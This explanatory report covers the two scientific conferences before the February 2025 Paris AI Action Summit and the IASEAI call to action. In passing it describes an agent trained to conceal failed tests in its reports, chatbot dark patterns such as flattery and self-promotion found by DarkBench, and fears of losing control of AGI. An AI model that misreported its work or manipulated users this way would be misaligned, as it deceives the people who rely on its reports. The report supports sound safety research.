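# The two scientific conferences held in Paris before the February 2025 AI Action Summit

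## What were the two conferences, and how did they fit into the summit week?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence, co-chaired by France and India and held at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Two scientific conferences on AI ran at the same time in and near the city on 6 and 7 February. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new non-profit with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as president, held its first conference in the west of Paris, at the headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. The Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of six engineering schools, held "AI, Science and Society" on its campus in Palaiseau, a suburb to the south-west. The Palaiseau conference was part of the summit's official programme, but the IASEAI conference was not, judging by the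 French government's published calendars.

### The summits before Paris

The Paris summit was the third in a series. The British government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 29 governments and a handful of AI companies discussed catastrophic risks. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. In *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, a briefing for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, Bello (2025) credited these two meetings with three achievements, all concerning safety. Governments had commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI and had seen an interim version. Companies had made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a non-binding promise to define thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable unless the developer reduces them. Several governments had set up AI safety institutes, public bodies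 that help test models, and linked them in a network.

France widened the agenda and called its meeting an "action" summit. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists three aims: access to reliable AI for many more people, AI that uses less energy, and global governance that includes more countries. Officials divided the preparatory work into five tracks, on public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trusted AI, and global governance. Safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley Park, was now mainly part of the trusted AI track, along with disinformation, cybersecurity and discrimination. The organisers justified this by arguing that trust in AI needs science, solutions and standards, and that because Bletchley Park had already started the scientific work, it was time to build technical tools and agree on common standards.

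Competition was the other motive. President Emmanuel Macron wrote in the foreword to the press kit that the future of AI was a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence". Gulf Today's *France pitches AI summit as wake-up call for Europe* (2025) makes the same point, describing Europe as struggling to respond to the United States and China.

The scientific report from Bletchley Park, the International AI Safety Report, was published in full on 29 January 2025, eight days before the conferences. It reviews existing research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and covers their capabilities, their risks and how developers might reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, led the work. According to the UK government's press release that day, *First International AI Safety Report to inform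 discussions at AI Action Summit*, 100 experts contributed. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated experts, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. The British government provided the secretariat. The report was inspired by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, whose assessments give governments a common account of the science. The experts' questions for further research included how fast capabilities will advance, how the models work internally and how to design them to behave reliably.

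Bello expected the report to be presented at the summit. Bengio was also on the Palaiseau programme and, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI* from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, was at the IASEAI conference as well.

### The week by date

The French government called the six days from 6 to 11 February "AI Action Week". The calendar below follows the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) and the press kit.

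| Date | Event | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 February | Science Days: the conference "AI, Science and Society" | Institut Polytechnique de Paris, Palaiseau |
| 8–9 February | Cultural weekend, open to the public | Paris and other French cities |
| 10 February | First day of the summit: a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, then a dinner at the Élysée Palace | Grand Palais |
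| 11 February | Second day of the summit: plenary session of heads of state and government, and the summit's declaration | Grand Palais |
| 11 February | Business Day and more than 100 side events | Station F, a start-up campus, and elsewhere |

Macron started early, on 4 February, when he toured research centres that apply AI to science and health and then received scientists and Nobel laureates at the Élysée, Gulf Today reported.

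The organisers deliberately scheduled the scientific days first. Bello described them as a way to give diplomats an overview on which to base the discussions of 10 and 11 February. That is hard to take quite literally, because the Palaiseau programme ended on a Friday evening and the summit opened on the Monday, which left only a weekend for anything new said there or at the OECD to reach negotiators. According to the French government, five contact groups with more than 700 participants between them had already been working on the summit's results since the summer of 2024.

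### The Palaiseau conference

The full title was "AI, Science and Society: Connections, Collectives and Collaboration". Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and the French computing institute Inria, was general chair. Eric Moulines of the École Polytechnique, where the conference met, was local chair. The programme ran from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on both days, with plenary talks, round tables and parallel symposiums on subjects from the mathematics of machine learning to health and education.

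Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science and Society* names ten members of the scientific committee and lists seven of them with one of France's "AI clusters". According to the press kit, the state has given these nine university research centres €360 million, mainly to train more AI specialists. One of them, Hi! PARIS, supported the conference, according to Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI Action Summit Conference*. Its founders are the Institut Polytechnique, the business school HEC Paris, Inria and the national research centre CNRS. École Polytechnique (2025) put the cluster's award from the state at €70 million. None of these sums is a budget for the two days in Palaiseau, but they make it fairly clear that the French public research system ran the conference and that the government was paying for a good part of that system's work on AI.

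Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, opened the conference with Thierry Coulhon, president of the Institut Polytechnique, and Laura Chaubard, president of the École Polytechnique. Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) quotes Bouverot telling a packed lecture theatre that science can "help us think through this revolution". Coulhon told the scientists that they had a duty to tell heads of government what their research had found and what it had left open. According to the organisers' later account, Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), three ministers came over the two days, including Clara Chappaz, who was responsible for AI. Several thousand people attended, and the institute put both days on YouTube.

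The OECD, which was hosting the IASEAI conference in Paris, also listed two sessions of its own in Palaiseau on 7 February. One was a panel with the UK AI Safety Institute on risk thresholds for the most advanced models. The other presented a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers.

Sources describe the conference's standing slightly differently. The Institut Polytechnique called it a "key part" of the summit, the OECD called it a "satellite event", and ELLIS (2025), a European network of AI researchers, said the conference was colloquially known as "Science Days". These differences matter little, since the president's envoy opened the conference and the Foreign Ministry listed it in the official calendar.

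### IASEAI and its conference at the OECD

IASEAI incorporated as a non-profit in November 2024, about three months before its conference began. The CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that later joined as an affiliate, dates the idea to the period after the Bletchley Park summit, when, in its view, momentum towards cooperation on governing AI had stalled. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, chaired a steering committee that first met in May 2024. Its aim was an organisation that could speak for civil society worldwide on the safety and ethics of AI. Russell became president of the new association. Mark Nitzberg has served as interim executive director, and Amir Banifatemi sits on the board. IASEAI has since added a Council that develops its policies, with members from the AI company Hugging Face, IBM and the Ada Lovelace Institute, among others. The CDAC Network puts IASEAI's membership at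 more than 2,000.

Some of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, the group for which Bello wrote the summit briefing. The institute's grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), went online five days before the conference and gives the amount as $1.85 million for general support. IASEAI may have had other donors, and nothing ties this grant to the conference in particular, but it was presumably a large part of such a young organisation's budget. The grant also connects IASEAI to one side of the debate over the summits, since the institute has worked since 2014 to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks and publishes recommendations for each summit.

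Attendance was free but by invitation only. People who wanted to come had to submit a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry, *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Everyone else could watch a livestream.

The OECD gave the IASEAI conference some prestige as well as a venue. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, was one of the speakers, and its press office listed the conference first among the highlights in its *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025). But the OECD was only the host, and it had a separate event planned in the same building. On the conference's second morning, it was due to launch a framework through which AI companies report on how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Chappaz, the French minister for AI, was on the guest list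 for that launch.

### Whether the IASEAI conference was part of the summit

Neither version of the official programme mentions IASEAI. The French Foreign Ministry listed only the Palaiseau conference for 6 and 7 February. The press kit also lists only Palaiseau for those dates, but introduces it with "for example", so officials may have had other scientific events in mind.

The summit's rules for side events also suggest that IASEAI was not an official one. Under the French government's *Charter for the official recognition of Side-Events of the AI Action Summit*, organisers could apply for official recognition and the right to use the summit's logo, but could expect no support from the state. Events had to be free and take place on 11 February, or between 6 and 11 February if they were held in the evening. IASEAI was free, but it ran all day on 6 and 7 February, so it did not meet the date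 requirement.

The charter was not the only way to get a label. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *AI Action Summit 2025*, a notice from the AI cluster in Nice, advertises a day of workshops in Sophia Antipolis on 8 February under the summit's label, as part of the cultural weekend. IASEAI could conceivably have been an exception too, but the calendars show no sign of this, and at least one institution with speakers at both conferences distinguished between them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Faculty Participate in Global AI Conferences* describes only the Palaiseau conference as "part of the AI Action Summit".

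The calendars and the charter indicate that the IASEAI conference was an independent meeting that its organisers timed for the summit. People probably grouped both meetings under "Science Days" because the phrase could mean the dates as well as the event. *Navigating New Frontiers* (Murugesan, 2025) used it for the opening two days of a week-long programme, and the IASEAI conference took place at the OECD on those same days.

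The charter required official side events to promote the summit and its objectives. IASEAI was independent, so it did not have to do this, and on 7 February it issued its own ten-point call to action.

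## What did speakers at the IASEAI conference argue?

IASEAI based its call to action on more than 40 talks given over two days. Many speakers wanted governments to regulate AI more tightly, but for different reasons. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Anca Dragan and Max Tegmark talked mainly about whether people could control very capable systems. Joseph Stiglitz, Maria Ressa and Kate Crawford talked mainly about harm that companies could do, or were already doing, with systems that work as intended.

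The consultancy Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* describes an "overwhelming consensus" among the leading AI researchers there that nobody should pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, without knowing how to control it. *IASEAI '25* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, notes that the conference mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety, so this agreement is weak evidence of what the wider field thought. The agreement also leaves open whether anyone should build AGI. Dragan is head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build it, while Tegmark does not want anyone to.

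### Russell on proving safety first

Russell opened the conference by saying that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, and that "we are currently pursuing a third option". According to Forrester, Russell compared the situation to the whole human race boarding an aeroplane that has no safety standards and must never land.

The "never land" part of the analogy matters most. Ordinary aircraft land, mechanics inspect them, and manufacturers learn from crashes. In *AI*, a talk from the year before, Russell (2024) started from the premises that people have to plan for systems more capable than themselves and that human control is essential. If such a system escaped control, nobody could count on a second attempt, so trial and error, which made most technologies safe, would be the wrong method.

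In a question session summarised by Stellar Moments, Russell proposed that governments set red lines for how AI systems behave and require developers to prove compliance before deployment, instead of paying fines after a disaster. He disagreed that this would hold the industry back. Early domestic electricity often caused fires and electrocutions, and insurers responded by founding Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies products. Russell argued that electricity would have spread with much more difficulty without it.

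The comparison with aircraft is less helpful on how to prove that an AI system is safe. Aviation engineers know what an engine failure is and have a century of accidents to learn from, but there is no equivalent list of failures for a system that can write code, give medical advice and operate other software. According to an attendee's blog, SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), Benjamin Hilton of the UK's AI Safety Institute offered a partial answer in "safety cases", a method from other high-risk industries. The developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell wants, although the strength of the argument depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

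Russell also had a more immediate worry, which does not depend on AI becoming more capable than people. In an AFP interview that week, carried by The News International, he said he feared weapons in which the AI decides whom to attack and when, and that governments were responsible for setting up safeguards.

### Hinton on whether AI understands

Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, gave his keynote, titled "What Is Understanding?", remotely. Scientists still disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, understand what they read and write. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Hinton compared this disagreement to the early disputes over climate change and argued that without a consensus people would misjudge what AI can do.

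Hinton argued against the view that a language model is only a better autocomplete. Old autocomplete programs stored tables of common word combinations. A language model stores no sentences. It represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts them to suit the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". Hinton compared words to flexible Lego blocks. In a talk at the Perimeter Institute, he described the same blocks as having a thousand dimensions and many hands, and changing shape depending on how the hands connected. He thinks that understanding, in people as well as in models, is finding shapes that fit together.

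Critics also argue that models do not understand because they make things up. Hinton replied that human memory works the same way, because people reconstruct events and often get details wrong while keeping the overall meaning. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton* summarises a very similar lecture, in which Hinton used the example of John Dean, a Watergate witness who described meetings that never happened but got the gist right.

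Hinton's last step was to compare how fast people and digital models share knowledge. According to the TeamDay summary, he said that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, so people share knowledge slowly. Identical copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then pool the changes to their internal numbers, which can amount to trillions of bits. Hinton called the implication that AI will overtake people a "very scary conclusion".

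Not everyone accepts the first part of Hinton's argument. Nick Frosst, a former protégé of Hinton's and co-founder of the AI company Cohere, later debated him on stage and called language models "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree", according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. But consciousness is different from understanding, and the case for caution may not need either. Tegmark told the conference that the danger was competent AI, whether or not it was conscious or evil, according to slides by the computer scientist Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington (*What happened at the Paris AI Summit*). Hinton's point about sharing knowledge is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how fast AI learns and is not a reason to expect that AI will pursue the wrong goals.

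### Dragan on how training goes wrong

Dragan did give a reason, which Forrester quotes: "There is a clear technical path to misalignment." Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what people want from it. Forrester doesn't report the steps in her argument, but her other talks indicate where she thinks the difficulty lies. In *What to optimize for*, the abstract of a July 2025 lecture, Dragan calls the choice of what to optimise "deeper and harder" than the question of how to optimise it. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) discusses the related problem that developers may have the wrong model of the people whose wishes they want the AI to follow.

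Chatbot training shows how this can happen. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. The chatbot learns to get high scores, which makes it helpful only as long as the scores match what people want. Suppose an AI agent repairs some software and the raters see only its written report. An agent that leaves out a failed test will get a better rating than one that reports it, so training will reward concealment even though nobody asked for it. A more capable agent would probably find more ways to score well without doing what people want.

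Two months after the conference, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025), including Dragan, published Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety. They named four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrated on technical measures against the first two. Against misalignment, they proposed better training and oversight, as well as monitoring and access controls that could limit the harm if the model turned out misaligned anyway.

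Evi Micha's talk, "Axioms for AI Alignment From Human Feedback", identified a further problem, which arises even if every rater is honest and well informed. Raters disagree, and the reward model has to combine their choices somehow. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. Take five raters and three possible answers:

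| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Three of the five raters prefer A to B, and three prefer A to C, so A beats both by majority vote. But if every rater compares every pair once, A wins six comparisons, B wins seven and C wins two. Because each pair is compared equally often, the model ranks the answers by total wins, so B scores highest and the chatbot learns to give answer B.

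One could defend B as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But Micha and her co-authors also showed that when the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard method can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. They called the study of such cases "linear social choice", after the theory of voting, and designed rules for learning rewards that avoid both failures. They proved mathematically that these failures can happen, but did not measure how often they happen in commercial chatbots.

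### Tegmark's case for tool AI

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute, one of IASEAI's funders. He proposed solving the control problem by not building AGI. In Knott's summary, he argued that people want better healthcare and do not want robot overlords, and that "tool AI" can provide one without the other. Tool AI means systems built for bounded tasks and kept under human direction. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that Tegmark made the same argument in Lisbon three months earlier and called himself an optimist about what such tools could do. Yoshua Bengio also told the IASEAI conference that he favoured tightly constrained systems.

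Besides preferring tools, Tegmark argued that the United States and China are in a "suicide race", because companies are close to building AGI and nobody knows how to control it. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* quotes him as saying that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control". It would follow that each country should stop its own companies out of self-interest, without waiting to trust the other, and that an international agreement could come afterwards.

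This works only if both governments believe they could not keep control. A government that thought it had an even chance of keeping control might still race, especially if it expected its rival to try anyway.

Tegmark's model for domestic regulation was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that has to approve a medicine before a company can sell it. He said that drug companies do not tell the FDA that next year's release is inevitable, and that the sandwich shop next to OpenAI's headquarters has to meet more safety standards than the company's AI does. He wanted the most advanced models to undergo a similarly rigorous inspection before release.

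Drug approval shows that governments can make an industry wait, but the analogy fits AI imperfectly. A drug trial tests one substance against a particular illness, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Timing is a bigger problem, because if Tegmark is right about AGI, a company could lose control of a model while training or testing it, before applying to release it. The comparison with nuclear reactors that he made to AFP that week fits better, because the safety check comes before construction. He said that anyone who wants to build a reactor outside Paris must first show government-appointed experts that it is safe. Dean Ball, who opposed Tegmark in a later debate about banning superintelligence, put more weight on experimentation, competition and the practical obstacles to regulation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. The debate also covered the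 limits of FDA-style rules.

It is also unclear whether companies would limit themselves to building tools. An assistant that plans and acts by itself saves its user more time than one that waits for each instruction, so developers have a commercial reason to add autonomy gradually.

### Mitchell's case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, argued against developing fully autonomous AI agents. She and three colleagues had taken the same position in a paper posted two days before the conference, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They sorted AI agents into levels by how much the system decides for itself. The levels range from a model that processes text without influencing what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code of its own. They examined the values at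 stake at each level and found that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control. Safety worried them most, because safety failures can kill people and damage other values too.

Mitchell's rule differs from Tegmark's proposal, although both speakers opposed the unchecked pursuit of AGI. A narrow program that trades shares without supervision is autonomous but far from AGI, and a very knowledgeable chatbot that only answers questions is general but has little autonomy. Mitchell's rule is more practical for regulators, who can check what a system has permission to do more easily than they can decide whether it counts as AGI.

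However, rising risk does not by itself justify a ban on full autonomy, because benefits can also grow with autonomy, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge when they set out the trade-offs. They must also show that the risks of full autonomy outweigh the benefits to users. In another session, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, pointed out that autonomous agents have long worked in finance, SCTY reported. Full autonomy in a limited setting is therefore not new, and the paper's case is strongest for agents that can act in many settings at once.

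Groups of AI agents can fail in ways that tests of a single agent would miss. Zhijing Jin presented GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. The lake starts with 100 tonnes. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then talk to each other, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake recovers fully. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the same catch would empty the lake.

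Jin and her co-authors ran the simulation with 15 language models. Even the best kept the resource going for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs, and most models nearly always exhausted it. The researchers attributed this to poor reasoning about how each catch would affect the group in the long term. Letting the agents talk to each other helped, as did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the test identified a type of failure and a simple way to reduce it.

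### Stiglitz on what companies want

Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate economist at Columbia University, thought the main problems with AI were social and political, not technical. He argued that companies are themselves misaligned because their interests differ from society's, and gave the US healthcare system as an example. Economists since Adam Smith have used the term "invisible hand" to describe how self-interest in a market is supposed to end up serving everyone. According to SCTY, Stiglitz said that the hand often seems invisible because "it's not there". He thought regulation could bring AI closer to the public good but would always be imperfect.

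In his slides, *AI and Economic Risk* (2025), Stiglitz explained how the gap between companies and society could widen. He expected AI, on balance, to replace workers rather than make them more productive, which would increase inequality unless governments acted. Poor countries might suffer most, because AI lowers the value of unskilled labour, their key asset. A few dominant companies would make inequality worse. Their profits increase economic inequality, which gives the rich more political influence, which they can use to keep taxes low and competition law weak. Stiglitz called this a vicious circle. According to Knott, he described trillion-dollar companies in his talk as "testimony to regulatory failure".

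Stiglitz's second argument was that AI could make information cheaper to process but reduce the supply of good information. Information is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of a fact leaves just as much of it for everyone else. But private organisations produce most of it and need to earn something from it. If a newspaper pays for an investigation and a chatbot gives readers the findings, fewer readers visit the newspaper. The newspaper then loses income and cuts its reporting, which leaves later chatbots with less good material to learn from. Stiglitz said the net effect was uncertain. By March 2026 he sounded more pessimistic, telling Fortune (2026) that the problem was one of "garbage in, garbage out".

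He asked governments to combine regulation, taxes, intellectual property law and accountability. He argued that Section 230, a US law, had removed online platforms' responsibility for what they spread, and that governments should restore it and hold AI companies to the same standard. He thought the EU's laws on digital markets and digital services went in the right direction but probably needed strengthening. Copyright exceptions such as "fair use" might need rewriting, he said, though badly designed rules could stifle creativity. He also questioned the hurry over AI, because he was not sure its benefits were large outside some areas of medicine, and he saw little value in living standards rising slightly faster if people and laws could not adjust in time.

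Stiglitz and Tegmark could agree on going slower. They differ partly because Stiglitz limited his talk to short- and medium-term risks, but they also disagree about what would count as a solution. If engineers learned to control AGI perfectly, Tegmark's main fear would go away, but Stiglitz's would not, because the AGI would still serve the company that owned it. Conversely, tax and copyright reform would be of little use if Tegmark is right that AGI means "game over". Stiglitz's view also raises a difficulty for Tegmark's approval scheme, because if large companies can weaken competition law, they can presumably weaken a safety regulator too.

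### Ressa and Chetwynd on the information system

Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize and runs the Philippine news site Rappler, argued that the harm was already visible. According to Knott, she said democracies were electing autocratic leaders because the online information system was broken and "rewards lying". She said this had happened first in the Philippines and was now happening in the United States. She particularly blamed recommender algorithms, which choose what each social network user sees. These generally favour posts that hold attention, and a false but outrageous post can do that better than an accurate one. Ressa told the AI specialists in the audience that they were partly responsible.

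Ressa had become a target herself after publishing analyses of online data. In *HOPE COMES FROM ACTION*, a speech at the Vatican two weeks before the conference, Ressa (2025) compared the moment to the rise of fascism 80 years earlier.

Phil Chetwynd, global news director of Agence France-Presse, called the emergency "existential" and said that a tipping point was near. He and Ressa had discussed the subject in public in June 2024. In the transcript from Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, Ressa says that one can almost track the rise of lies to the spread of social media. That is evidence of a correlation, and prices, migration and much else also affect elections, so her claim about why voters choose autocrats goes further than the evidence she gave. The narrower claim that platforms can profit from spreading falsehoods does not depend on her claim about voters.

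In *Meeting Maria Ressa (Again)*, ajsanjoaquin (2025), a Filipino researcher who presented a poster at the conference, recalls asking Ressa in 2017 how to hold American platforms accountable and concludes that she still had no clear solution. Stiglitz's slides, by contrast, recommend rules against "dangerous virality", which he defined as posts spreading faster than anyone can answer them.

Chatbots can influence people more directly than a news feed because they talk to each user individually. Esben Kran presented DarkBench, a test for "dark patterns", meaning design tricks that steer users against their own interests. Its 660 prompts cover six categories and test, for example, whether a chatbot favours its maker's products, flatters the user, poses as a friend to keep the conversation going, or quietly changes the meaning of a text while rewriting it. Kran and his co-authors tried the prompts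 on 14 models from five companies and used other language models to judge the replies. They found dark patterns in 48% of replies on average, with rates from 30% to 61% depending on the model. Changes of meaning were the most common, appearing in 79% of the relevant replies, and flattery was the least common, at 13%.

The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out this behaviour, so 48% is not the rate in everyday use. The variation between models is more informative, because it suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour.

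### Crawford on energy

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft Research and the University of Southern California, spoke about the environmental impact of AI. She used the Jevons paradox to answer the common argument that energy use is less of a worry because models keep getting more efficient. Greater efficiency makes something cheaper, so people use more of it, and total consumption can rise. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

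Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day and uses 10 units of energy for each, or 10 million units in total. Engineers then halve the energy per answer to 5 units. If the lower price attracts more users and daily questions rise to three million, the total rises to 15 million units. If questions rise to only 1.5 million, the total falls to 7.5 million. Total energy use rises only if the number of questions more than doubles, so the paradox can occur but doesn't always.

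Crawford thought it might well apply to AI. Her example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and efficient models had attracted worldwide attention just before the conference. She wanted regulators to make companies fully disclose their energy sources, emissions and product life cycles. She also suggested that the EU could include climate risks in the risk assessments under its AI Act. Her demand for data is sensible even if she was wrong about DeepSeek, because outsiders can't tell which of the two cases above is closer to the truth without figures from the companies.

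### Hadfield on legal capacity

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, told a panel on strategic foresight on the closing day that "we don't currently know what limits and requirements and standards" to set, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Most of the proposals above depend on governments knowing this. She concluded that governments should immediately start building the capacity to respond, and should be as inventive about law as engineers are about technology. SCTY reports that she wanted this capacity inside existing legal and economic systems instead of in a separate layer of AI rules.

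On the same panel, according to SCTY, Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to simple parallels between AI and purely destructive technologies, because AI has good uses as well as bad ones. Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves serious attention. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy group, wanted countries to cooperate on safety standards that allow for cultural differences.

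Governments can act on Hadfield's position before experts agree on how large the risks are. The drawback is that a government could build capacity for years and never set a limit. But Tegmark's approval scheme would need much of what she described, including officials who can judge a safety case.

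## What did the IASEAI call to action ask for, and what became of it?

SCTY reported that Russell presented the ten-point call to action when he closed the IASEAI conference on 7 February 2025. The summit opened three days later. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the call was addressed to lawmakers, academics and the public. The Center for AI Policy instead lists policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, so it is unclear whether IASEAI was also asking companies to do anything.

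IASEAI published the full call to action on its website. Accounts of the conference mention only five of its requests. The Schwartz Reisman Institute lists three: recognising the significance of new AI developments, preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society, and increasing publicly funded research. The other two are global cooperation and binding safety standards. The accounts don't specify who each request was addressed to, but academics and the public could do little about most of them without governments.

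### Who was behind the text

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, IASEAI derived the ten points from the research and deliberations at the conference. IASEAI issued the statement on the same day as the last talks, so that can only be partly true of the wording, and somebody presumably drafted most of it in advance. Reports of the closing session include no drafters' names and no mention of a vote or signatures.

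The call is therefore best read as the position of IASEAI, which was then three months old. Hinton, Stiglitz and Dragan spoke at the conference, but that does not mean they supported every point. The Council that now develops IASEAI's policies was formed later, so if anyone formally approved the text, it was probably the board or the steering committee.

Russell put his own name to the appeal. He called highly capable AI probably "the biggest event in human history" and said the world must make sure it was not the last. He also said that the cooperative spirit of the summits gave him hope.

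### What a government would have to do

Some of the five requests are much easier to check than others.

| Request | What a government would have to do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the significance of new developments in AI | Acknowledge it in a speech, strategy or joint statement | Read the statement, though nothing else need change |
| Prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society | Decide which disruptions count and pass measures against them | Hardly at all without a definition |
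| Increase publicly funded research | Raise the research budget | Compare budgets, given a starting year |
| Cooperate globally | Join an agreement or a shared institution | Look up who has joined, though joining may change little |
| Adopt binding safety standards | Pass a law with requirements and penalties, and appoint someone to enforce it | Read the law and follow its enforcement |

The first two are statements of principle. A government could recognise the significance of AI and then do nothing, or do the opposite of what IASEAI wanted, since AI's importance is also the usual argument for building it faster. Preventing disruption could mean many things, because almost any useful technology disrupts something. A government would have to decide whether to address election disinformation, mass unemployment or an AI system that nobody can shut down, and these need quite different laws.

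Research funding is easier to measure. But the request, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute words it, covers publicly funded research in general, so a government could meet it by paying scientists to make AI more capable.

The request for global cooperation is also easy to meet, because attending a summit is a form of cooperation. Knott ended his slides on the summit week with a stricter standard: politicians' decisions should impose "real, auditable constraints" on the systems that large technology companies develop.

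Binding safety standards come closest to passing that test. The law enforces them, unlike the voluntary promises that companies made in Seoul. The Center for AI Policy gave the usual reason for wanting them, that voluntary commitments had already proved insufficient. To comply with the call, a government would have to name the systems the standards cover, set out what their developers must demonstrate, choose an inspector and set a penalty.

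It is hard to specify what developers must demonstrate. In *AI's Fast-Forward Button*, a commentary for the Global Governance Institute, Lusinchi (2025) reports that Dragan acknowledged at the conference that companies lack common tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a law required developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one company might give the model a written exam while another watched novices use it in a laboratory. Both could report a pass, but a regulator could not compare the results to tell which model was safer.

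Most guardrails check a model's outputs one at a time. At the same conference, Jaime Fernández Fisac, a robotics researcher at Princeton, argued that safety also depends on what happens after the output and on how users react to it, and that statistical assurances become unreliable when a failure could be catastrophic. If a chatbot receives 1,000 dangerous requests a day, a filter that stops 99.9% of them lets about one through. That may be acceptable if the result is an insult, but not if it is a working recipe for a weapon. A standard that only set a pass rate for individual outputs would not account for this difference.

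Opponents of regulation can take these difficulties as a reason to wait. Lusinchi quotes Dean Ball, the policy researcher who later debated Tegmark, describing a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which businesses do not know how to comply and policymakers cannot describe objectively what compliance would look like. Ball also cites an estimate that EU-style process-based compliance adds 5–17% to the cost of corporate AI use, though this leaves out the cost of any accidents that the rules prevent. But the chicken-and-egg problem is real, and it makes the request for research money more important than it looks, because somebody has to develop the tests before a law can require them.

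### Whether IASEAI was preaching to the converted

The main criticism of the conference was that most people there were already committed to AI safety. It came from the Center for AI Policy, which itself wanted enforceable rules. Its delegate thought the debate had to include people who oppose regulation because they worry about competitiveness or national security, or distrust government oversight. The delegate also suggested compromises that might appeal to them, such as strict requirements for high-risk uses and few for the rest.

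The admissions process supports this criticism, because IASEAI chose attendees only from people who had applied for an invitation. Forrester also noted that academics, governments and AI developers were there, but the ordinary companies that buy AI were "conspicuously absent". Forrester thought this a missed opportunity, because those customers currently have the most leverage to demand safer products.

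IASEAI could point to the range of its speakers. According to ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, they included Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Lusinchi credited the event with "intellectual diversity". This is a better answer to a complaint about expertise than to the Center for AI Policy's criticism, because a journalist, an economist and a computer scientist can bring different knowledge and still agree that governments should regulate. The published accounts don't describe anyone at the OECD arguing against regulation.

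New associations also normally begin by gathering people who share their aims. That is a good defence of the conference but a weaker defence of the call, because governments are likely to ask how many people support a list of requests.

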